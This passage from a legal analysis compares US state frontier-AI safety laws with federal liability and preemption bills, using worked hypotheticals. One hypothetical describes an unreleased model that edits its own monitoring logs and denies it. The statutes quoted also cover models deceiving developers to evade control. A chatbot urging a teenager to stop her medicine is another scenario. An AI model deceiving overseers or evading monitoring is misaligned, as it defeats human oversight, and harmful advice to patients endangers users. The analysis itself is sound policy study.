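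The switch to revenue matters most for a new company with rich investors and few customers. A startup that spent $2 billion training a model but earned only $20 million a year would have been a large developer under New York's original text, but not under the amended text. It would still have to file the short report and the incident reports. But in all three states the main penalty clause applies only to a "large frontier developer", so the startup could apparently ignore those duties without facing that penalty. An attorney general would have to use some other law against it.

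| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as first signed | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and implement | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | No | No |
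| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who seeks that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
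| Private right of action for victims | None created | Expressly none | Expressly none | Expressly none |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after signing, before the amendment | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plan and audit from 2028 |

### Safety plans and incident reports

The statutes call the safety plan a "frontier AI framework", which is unrelated to the frameworks that senators publish. The plan addresses only catastrophic risk, which all three current laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful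 human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself.

A plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. None of the laws requires a particular level of safety. In California and Illinois, the developer describes how it "approaches" each subject, so a company that candidly described a weak approach might comply. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is slightly more demanding because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

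The developer may also change its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It could drop a promised test on June 1, release a model on June 10 and announce the change on June 30. But it would have to publish a report on the model by June 10, summarizing its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the plan, so an attentive reader might notice that the test was missing.

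Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and three of the four kinds defined in the current statutes require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would normally not have to report it. New York's original text would have required a report if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. SB 53 was also broader before amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to the California Legislature analysis.

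California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for a company to say that it was still investigating. In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

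All three states exempt these reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a statement of its owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law, before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. Officials have no stated power to refuse a complete filing, so this is registration rather than licensing. After a hearing, a state agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing.

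### The audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Skadden. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor needs experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can insist on security measures, such as having the auditor read them on its premises.

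The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on plans and disclosures and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to decide whether a model is safe. A developer with an undemanding plan could therefore receive a clean report each year. The audit is likely to be more useful against a company that adopts a demanding plan and fails to follow it, because the auditor must describe any material departure from the rules and the reason for it.

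The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A bad report does not stop the developer from releasing a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to have an audit done, and could use the findings to show that the developer broke its own plan. But the text does not make clear how much of the report the attorney general may see. One clause gives officials access "with redactions", while another exempts any unredacted version they hold from public records requests, which implies that they may sometimes have one.

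### What an attorney general can punish

The four main violations are the same in all three current laws:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about the safety plan
- failing to report an incident
- failing to follow the developer's own plan

Illinois also makes failing to have an audit a violation. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, an alert from the law firm Steptoe, gives failures to publish, disclose and report as examples of possible violations. The fourth violation comes closest to a duty to be safe, but it depends on what the developer promised.

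Harm alone does not make a company a violator under these statutes. A company that promises to test every model for its ability to help make toxins and then skips a test has broken the law, even if the model harms nobody. A company that promises only a brief internal review, carries it out, and releases a model that helps a terrorist kill 60 people may not have broken the law, as long as its plan covered the required subjects, its public statements were accurate and it reported the deaths on time. The size of a penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so harm could presumably increase what a violator pays.

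New York's original act would have treated the second company differently. It barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It also required appropriate safeguards, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. The 60 deaths would fall below the 100-person line, but the state could have acted before anyone died because the rule concerned the risk at the time of release. Harm done by a human criminal counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the crime was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented it. A jury in a negligence case would have to answer much the same questions.

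The 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed the ban, the safeguards duty and the injunction clause. Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* describes the act's core transparency requirements as "largely intact". That is fair, but the description doesn't cover the ban, which was a safety rule.

The penalties fell by 90 percent in both California and New York. SB 53's maximum went from $10 million to $1 million before enactment. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that Hochul pressed for much lower figures than the sponsors wanted, and concludes that "the stakes are modest." For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

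A developer that skipped a promised test, claimed to have run it and then hid the resulting deaths would have committed at least three violations. The maximum penalty for three would be $3 million in California, and perhaps $7 million in New York or Illinois if a court counted the second and third as subsequent violations. New York and Illinois use the words "for each day" only in the $1,000 penalty for not filing the ownership statement, which suggests that their legislators did not want the larger penalty to grow daily. A state could still argue that each day of delay was a new violation.

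The case for penalizing developers who break their own safety commitments is that nobody yet agrees on what adequate safety testing is, so detailed state standards written now might be bad ones. Disclosure also gives officials evidence for later rules. California legislators make roughly this argument in SB 53's findings, where they acknowledge that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", a phrase that also appears in New York's findings. Neither legislature required due care in the operative sections, so the attorney general cannot seek a penalty for its absence. Some of the companies regulated under this lighter approach also support it. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously, the Daily Herald reports.

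### What remains for injured people

All three legislatures preserved ordinary state claims. SB 53 provides that its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the New York and Illinois acts use the same words. The families of the 60 victims could still sue the developer under state law for negligence or a defective product, but they would face the usual problems of proof, including the argument that the terrorist was the real cause. They would receive none of the penalty, which in Illinois would go into a fund run by the attorney general.

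New York's amended act provides that nothing in it shall "establish, authorize or create a private right of action" for violations, and Illinois has nearly the same clause. California's SB 53 has no such clause and requires only that a civil penalty come from an action "brought only by the Attorney General". The difference could matter a little because California's unfair competition law lets people who have lost money or property sue over business practices that violate other statutes. They can generally obtain an injunction or get their money back, but not damages for an injury, so the law would be of almost no use to a bereaved family. A customer who paid for a model because of a false safety report might be able to use it.

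The statutes may help families more by creating evidence. If the developer skipped a test promised in its published plan, a jury might well find it careless, provided the test would have revealed the danger. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if the legislature meant the law to prevent that kind of injury. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a disclosure law, and that breaking a promise in a voluntary part of its plan proves nothing about reasonable care. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the exemption does not, on its face, stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copies. Illinois developers must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and five years afterward, so it should still exist when a family sues.

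New York also preserves the developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for any harm. This clause has little effect in the amended act because the act's penalties do not depend on harm. It seems to be left over from the original version, under which the attorney general might have had to show that a model's release could cause a disaster.

California's SB 53 gives employees stronger rights than victims. It protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, that they reasonably believe the company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or has violated the act. An employee fired after making such a report could sue, and would have to show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing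 evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. A court could award the employee legal fees and order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, so an outside tester would need to rely on other law.

Illinois copied most of California's reporting rights but not its rules on proof and fees. Instead, it amended its general Whistleblower Act, under which employees can already sue, to bar retaliation against anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including employees outside the safety team. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section in either version, so employees there would depend on the state's general labor law.

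### Audits as evidence in California

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI systems. One of them, SB 813 by state senator Jerry McNerney, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one, and McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary.

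According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an earlier version of the bill, from March 2025, offered participating developers "civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application" if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified it. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and described it as an affirmative defense against certain claims. A certified developer could have defeated a covered claim even if it had been careless, much as a developer could under the RISE Act.

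The enacted law has no liability shield. In a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit under one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). California thus made audits count as evidence, while the Hawley–Blumenthal framework left open whether a license would block a lawsuit, count as evidence or make no difference. This gives developers only a small advantage, because a judge would probably have let them mention a serious independent audit anyway. A jury could still find an audited developer negligent.

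The clause can also help the injured person, since it refers to an audit that someone has "performed", whether or not the developer passed it. If an auditor warned that a model's safeguards were easy to bypass and the developer did nothing, the audit would be among the best evidence against the developer. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against commissioning a thorough audit. Skipping one carries little legal risk under SB 813, which creates no liability solely for failing to meet its standards.

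The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Because it regulates auditors, it probably helps developers in court only indirectly, since a jury may trust a registered auditor more. Under SB 813, the agency must accept, where practicable, audits prepared under substantially similar requirements, so a company might be able to use its required annual Illinois audit from 2028 in a California lawsuit.

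## Three events under the federal bills and the state statutes

The state statutes and the federal bills would seldom penalize the same conduct. This comparison assumes that all are in force in late 2028 and apply to one company, which trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earns $2 billion a year, and runs a chatbot that anyone in the country can use. The New York statute is the RAISE Act as amended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm alert, describes the three states as using "the same core regulatory template", so their statutes usually lead to the same result.

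### A teenager harmed by a chatbot

A 15-year-old girl with epilepsy tells the chatbot that her medicine makes her tired. Over several weeks, the chatbot encourages her to stop taking it. She has a long seizure that leaves her with a permanent brain injury, and a jury would value her harm at $3 million.

Under the AI LEAD Act, she could sue through a legal representative, and the US attorney general or a state attorney general could also seek damages on her behalf. She would have to prove one of the Act's four grounds for liability and that it was a proximate cause of the seizure. Causation should be easier to prove here than in many chatbot cases, because a neurologist can explain what happens when a patient suddenly stops an epilepsy drug. The company's best reply might be that she was going to stop anyway. The Act sets no cap on damages, so she could recover the full $3 million and reasonable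 attorney's fees.

The state statutes would probably not apply, because one injury is far below their threshold for a catastrophic risk. But a developer must also report a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", for which one injured person is enough. The statutes do not define loss of control. An attorney general could argue that the company lost control when the chatbot gave advice on prescription drugs despite instructions never to do so. The company would answer that a bad reply is not a loss of control. The company's reading seems better, since otherwise developers would have to report every mistaken answer that injured someone. Even if the attorney general won, the penalty would go to the state.

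The Romney-led bill would do nothing for the girl, because it concerns only weapons and cyber risks.

The company could not claim immunity under the RISE Act either, because the girl is not a licensed professional. If her neurologist had asked the chatbot how to reduce the dose and passed on a wrong answer, the company might be immune from her federal claim as well as her state ones, provided it met the Act's conditions. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) grants immunity from "civil liability" without limiting it to state law, so if Congress passed both bills, a court might have to decide which one prevailed. If the neurologist had only recommended the chatbot and the girl had used it herself, the immunity would probably not apply, since it covers a product "when used by a learned professional".

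### A hidden incident that hurts nobody

An unreleased model doing routine coding inside the company edits the logs that its operators use to monitor it, then denies doing so. Engineers conclude that it could hide a cyberattack in the same way. The executives don't tell any regulator, and a month later they publish a statement that none of their models has ever tried to evade monitoring.

The state statutes cover this case. Each state's attorney general would have to prove that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and that it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company would dispute the increased risk because the model was only doing routine work, but its own engineers' conclusion would be strong evidence against the company. The false statement would be a separate violation. All three statutes excuse a developer's reasonable, good-faith statements,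 but that would not help executives who knew about the logs.

With two violations, the company could owe up to $2 million in California. If courts treated the false statement as a subsequent violation, the company could also owe up to $4 million each in New York and Illinois, for a total of up to $10 million.

The states would first have to find out about the event. Each must set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report an incident. Outsiders would rarely know about an event like this one, so a report would most likely come from the engineers.

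Nobody could sue under the AI LEAD Act over this event. The attorneys general may sue only over violations of its sections on liability and contract terms, and a developer does not violate the liability sections until somebody suffers harm. Even if the story leaked and the company's shares fell, its investors could not sue under the Act, because the Senate text defines harm in terms of "the effect of the use" of the product.

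The Romney-led bill probably would not apply either. It requires developers to report on how they carry out safety testing and cybersecurity standards, but not to report incidents. It also covers only models that are "accessible to users in the United States", and the company could argue that an unreleased model is not. But the U.S. Senate text counts a company as a developer from the time it takes steps to start a training run, before any user could have access, which weakens that argument.

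Hiding the incident would have no immediate consequence for the company under the RISE Act. But if the company later sold the model to doctors or lawyers without describing the fault, it would not qualify for the Act's immunity, which requires it to document known failure modes.

### An attack that kills 60 people

Attackers use the company's released model to make a toxic gas and release it in a freight terminal. Sixty people die, and the contamination causes $1.2 billion in damage. The company had promised in its published safety plan to test whether the model could help with chemical weapons, but it skipped the test to meet a release date. It reports the attack to all three states on time.

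The families could sue under the AI LEAD Act. In a negligent design claim, they could argue that a better filter on questions about toxic gases would have been a safer design. The company would blame the attackers. But the Act imposes strict liability for products that are dangerous when someone misuses them "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and a company that had promised to test for this misuse would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

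If a jury awarded $5 million for each death, the families would receive $300 million. With the property damage, the total would be $1.5 billion. However, the Act may not let corporations sue. If it doesn't, and corporations own $1 billion of the damaged property, individuals could recover only $500 million under the Act, and the corporations would have to rely on state law.

Each state's attorney general would have a much easier case, because they would only have to prove that the company promised a test and skipped it, not that the test would have prevented the attack. But this is a single violation, so the company could owe at most $1 million in each state, or $3 million in all. That is less than a third of the maximum for the hidden incident, which hurt nobody. The deaths could push each penalty toward the maximum but could not raise the maximum.

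Under the Romney-led bill, the company's penalty would depend largely on whether it had run the evaluation the bill requires. If that was the test it skipped, and the attack came 200 days after release, the fine could reach $200 million, all of it payable to the government. If the company had run the evaluation and the office had raised no objection, it would probably owe nothing.

The RISE Act would not protect the company, since the attackers were not professionals serving a client. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that state senator Bill Cunningham introduced, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If the company had published both documents, the families would have to prove that skipping the test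 was reckless, when carelessness would normally be enough. SB 315, which the governor signed five months after Cunningham introduced his bill, contains no such shield.

The attackers' choice of weapon also matters. If people had used the model to shut down a hospital network and 60 patients had died, the attack would normally fall outside the state definition of catastrophic risk because people directed it. The Romney-led bill covers cyber risks whether or not people direct the attack. A truck bomb that the model helped to design would fall outside both the state definition and the Romney-led bill. The AI LEAD Act does not distinguish between weapons.

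The state statutes also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the amendments to SB 53. If the recipe for the gas was in a chemistry textbook, the company could argue that it had no duty to report the attack, though it would still have broken its promise to run the test.

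### The results side by side

The amounts below are the most the company could owe on the facts above. The AI LEAD Act would also let the US attorney general seek civil penalties, with no maximum.

| Event | Law | Does it apply? | Who can act | What they must prove | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager harmed | AI LEAD Act | Yes | The girl, US and state attorneys general | One of the four grounds, and causation | $3 million to the girl, plus legal fees |
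| Teenager harmed | Romney-led bill | No | Nobody | | Nothing |
| Teenager harmed | RISE Act | No immunity | The girl, under other law | The elements of that claim | Nothing under this bill |
| Teenager harmed | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Probably not | Nobody | | Nothing |
| Hidden incident | AI LEAD Act | No | Nobody | | Nothing |
| Hidden incident | Romney-led bill | Probably not | Nobody | | Nothing |
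| Hidden incident | RISE Act | Not yet | Nobody | | Nothing, but no immunity later |
| Hidden incident | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Yes | Each state's attorney general | A reportable incident, and a false statement | $2 million to California, $4 million each to New York and Illinois |
| Attack | AI LEAD Act | Yes | Families, other injured individuals, US and state attorneys general | One of the four grounds, and causation | $1.5 billion to victims, or $500 million if corporations cannot sue |
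| Attack | Romney-led bill | Yes | Under Secretary of Commerce, US attorney general | The company skipped the required evaluation | $200 million to the federal government |
| Attack | RISE Act | No immunity | Victims, under other law | The elements of that claim | Nothing under this bill |
| Attack | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Yes | Each state's attorney general | The company skipped a promised test | $1 million to each state |

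Of the six, only the AI LEAD Act would compensate the girl or the families for the harm they suffered. The state statutes penalize broken promises and missing reports whether or not anyone is hurt, so only they would be useful against the hidden incident. The Romney-led bill also penalizes breaches of procedure, but its daily fines are large enough to matter to a big company. None of the three events involves the professional users on whom the RISE Act's immunity depends.

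For the attack, the federal damages of $1.5 billion are 500 times the $3 million that the states could collect. The damages are less certain, because the families could lose on causation and the company might not have the money. But even if the families had only a one in 50 chance of winning, the company's expected cost would be $30 million, ten times the states' maximum. A company concerned only with money would therefore have much more reason to fear the families' lawsuit over the attack, though for the hidden incident it would have only the states to fear.

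### Whether breaking a state statute makes a model defective

Under the AI LEAD Act, breaking a product safety statute makes a product defective. The Act does not define "product safety statute," so a court would have to decide whether a state frontier statute qualifies. If one did, the families could use the skipped test to establish a defect, and would depend less on experts to explain how a better filter should work.

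The families could start with the Act's wording, "an applicable covered product safety statute", which is not limited to federal law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers any frontier model that is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A family in Ohio could therefore argue that it applied to the model that helped kill their relative, because New Yorkers used the same model. The families could also cite the purpose of the state laws. The legislatures of New York and California found that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless developers build it with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution", and both laws require large developers to follow their safety plans as well as publish them.

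The families' best argument is that the AI LEAD Act counts testing as part of a product's design, so if a model did not undergo a legally required test, its design does not comply with the law.

The company would answer that the federal clause depends on whether the product complies, whereas the state statutes regulate the developer. An ordinary product safety law sets requirements for the product, such as that a kettle switch itself off when it boils dry. The state statutes do not require a model to have any particular feature, and California's is titled the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

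The company could add that the duty to run the test came from its own plan. Under the families' reading, its model would be defective if it had promised ten tests and run nine. A rival's model would not be defective if the rival had promised one test and run it, even if that model were far more dangerous. Developers would respond by promising fewer tests, and it is hard to believe that the sponsors wanted that.

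New York's clause against private lawsuits is a weaker argument for the company, because the families' right to sue would come from Congress and the New York statute would only help show that the model was defective.

A violation establishes a defect outright, as Lanphear complained, so the company could not avoid that finding by showing that the test would have found nothing. It could still use that argument to contest causation, which the families must prove separately. A judge who found the defect rule harsh would have a reason to read "product safety statute" narrowly.

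The answer may depend on which duty the company broke:

- If it had promised a filter that blocks questions about toxic gases and released the model without one, the model itself would lack a feature that the law obliged the company to include. That is close to selling a kettle without its required switch, and a court could well find a defect.
- If it had reported the attack a week late, the delay could not have made the model defective, because the model was the same on the day the company released it.
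- A skipped test falls between these cases. The definition of design favors the families, but the company would have a respectable argument that a test is something it does and not part of what it sells.

The AI LEAD Act has a parallel rule for warnings, which may fit a missing transparency report better than the design rule does. The state statutes require the report to list a model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, so the report resembles a product's safety instructions. The warnings rule would not help the families much, since the attackers would have ignored any warning. It might help if another business had offered the model to the public and would have restricted access after reading about the risk.

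Developers would disagree about whether SB 315 should count as a product safety statute, because the clause that makes a violation a defect uses the same words as the one that lets a court consider compliance in the developer's favor. A company with a clean Illinois audit would want SB 315 to count so that it could cite the audit, while a company that had skipped a test would not.

Neither answer would help the girl with epilepsy, because a violation proves a defect only for the risks the statute aims to reduce. The duties in the state plans concern disasters, not one patient's medicine.

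The families might avoid the question by claiming breach of an express warranty, which does not depend on any safety statute. A promise to run a test may fail as a warranty because it describes what the company will do, not the product. A published statement that the model refuses requests about chemical weapons would support the claim much better. The state statutes would make it harder for a large developer to avoid warranty claims by staying silent, because it has to publish a plan, though it can still word the plan vaguely.

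## Whether federal law should set a floor or a ceiling for state law

In a suit under the AI LEAD Act, the families in the gas attack could cite a violation of a safety plan required by state law only if Congress left the state statutes in force. Since 2025 the White House and several members of Congress have tried to override some of those statutes, while others in Congress have tried to protect them.

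President Trump made the usual case for a ceiling in an executive order of December 2025, writing that state-by-state rules create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is hardest on start-ups. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, made a milder version of the argument at a panel a year later. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he said "preemption for its own sake" was not the objective, and that companies need a consistent standard to follow in every state.

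Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, answered that states have acted because Congress has not, and that they can test approaches for Congress to copy. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. But Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. The two sides disagree mainly about who may act if the federal rule turns out to be too weak.

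### The floor in the AI LEAD Act

Section 304 of the AI LEAD Act overrides state law "only where State law conflicts with the provisions of this Act". It also lets states adopt stronger protections that "align with the principles of harm prevention, accountability, and transparency". Developers could argue that a state law does not align with these principles, but even if they were right, the law would stand unless it conflicted with the Act.

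A conflict normally means that a company cannot obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Most state injury law creates neither problem, even where it is less generous to plaintiffs than the Act. If a state required proof of a safer alternative design in every design claim and the federal court did not, each rule could govern its own claim. Section 201 supports this reading because it protects rights under "applicable State law" from contract waivers, which would be pointless if the Act eliminated state claims. A state law that gave developers immunity could not block the federal claim, though it might still block the state one.

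Senator Blackburn's draft would leave most injury law alone, although she promoted it as one federal rulebook. Barnes & Thornburg points to a clause that preserves any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". But some of the draft's titles would displace state law, including one on digital replicas that would override newer state claims over a person's voice or likeness.

### The ten-year moratorium

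In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI. It contained no federal safety rules to replace them. It exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy, laws that carry criminal penalties, and generally applicable laws that treat AI the same as other systems with comparable functions.

An analysis from the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the moratorium would nevertheless block wrongful death suits, for instance after an autonomous vehicle kills a pedestrian, because the Supreme Court counts common law as a form of regulation. The case law is less clear. The Court has read federal bans on state "requirements" to cover injury suits. But the House used the words "law or regulation," and in 2002 the Court held that a federal ban on any state "law or regulation" setting boat safety standards did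 not cover such suits.

The exception for generally applicable laws would also have helped the pedestrian's family, since negligence law treats a robotaxi much as it treats any other car. The family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot would have had more trouble, because the company could have argued that no non-AI system has comparable functions. Most ordinary injury claims would probably have survived, but defendants could have raised the moratorium as a defense in every case. State liability rules written only for AI, such as California's ban on the defense that an AI acted autonomously, would probably have been unenforceable.

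Senators later negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium. It exempted generally applicable laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company might have argued that any large verdict imposed such a burden. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. The vote is good evidence against a moratorium that puts nothing in place of state law, but weaker evidence against a ceiling that comes with federal duties.

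### Executive Order 14365 and the White House framework

Trump's order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), could not repeal any state law. Only Congress, or an agency acting under a statute, can displace one. The order instead gave federal agencies ways to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
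- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allowed, deny those states part of their federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state ones.
- The FTC would explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

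One argument Trump gave the task force is that state laws regulate commerce beyond their borders. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork sold in the state even though most of the affected farmers were elsewhere.

Colorado was the order's main target. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, but Colorado replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the FTC sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's gives way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The order appears to have had some effect without a court victory, although Colorado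 may have had other reasons to rewrite its law. The order targeted "State AI laws", not ordinary negligence or product liability claims.

Trump told his advisers to recommend legislation, but barred them from proposing to override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or states' own use of AI. The White House published the resulting framework on March 20, 2026, and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to the law firm Proskauer, it wanted Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

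How that request would affect injured people depends on whether damages count as a penalty. If they do, the widow of a Florida State University shooting victim would lose her state claim against OpenAI, because a third party, the gunman, broke the law. If "penalizing" covers only fines, a state could arguably still let her recover compensation. The parents of a teenager whom a chatbot harmed directly would keep their claim on either reading, since no third party committed a crime.

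### The White House letter to Utah

Fiefia's HB 286 was a state frontier AI bill with a section on children. It would have required developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations and earned at least $500 million a year to publish a safety plan. Those with a large chatbot that minors could foreseeably reach would also have had to publish a child protection plan. They would have had to report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued.

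On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The order's promise on child safety covered only what the White House would propose to Congress, not its lobbying in the states. The letter still seems to conflict with that promise, since a narrower bill could have kept the child protection plan and dropped the rest. Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, plans to bring the proposal back.

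### The three-year freeze

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would impose federal duties on frontier developers in return for a ceiling on state law. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, developers would publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. They could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after a model's release.

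The draft defines development broadly, to include choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. He cites a case in which Congress had barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and California tried to ban the sale of certain pork instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, holding that it worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

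On that reading, the draft would override the state frontier statutes and much else:

- California's law requiring developers to disclose summaries of their training data
- a Texas ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material
- possibly chatbot safety laws like Idaho's, if companies could comply only by retraining their models

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Trahan's office agreed about the first of these, so the draft reached beyond catastrophic risk.

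A negligence suit over a developer's training choices would have survived preemption because the duty of care applies to everyone, but a new state liability statute would have been much less secure. If Ohio enacted the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which covers only advanced AI models, a developer could argue that the only way to avoid liability is to train the model differently, so the statute specifically regulates development.

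Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who wrote to Congress on June 16 to oppose the freeze. They predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the lawmakers. Bullock's examples support their prediction, since under the freeze companies would have had plausible arguments against laws that have little to do with frontier models.

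The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) described "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", because state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. This was a reasonable answer on enforcement, but a state could not add a rule if a new danger appeared, and Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Bullock makes the best case for accepting some preemption. He writes that xAI complied with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety plan, and that the state had no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such plans. He still considered the draft harmful as written, but would support a version that overrode only the state laws it replaced.

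### The FRONTIER Act and its proposed floor

Obernolte and Trahan moved most of the way toward that position on July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) identifies the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the target. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors and state procurement rules. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June draft, backed the bill.

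The word "new" is open to dispute because SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and California could argue that the law's obligations are not new. A court would have to weigh that argument against the sponsors' stated target.

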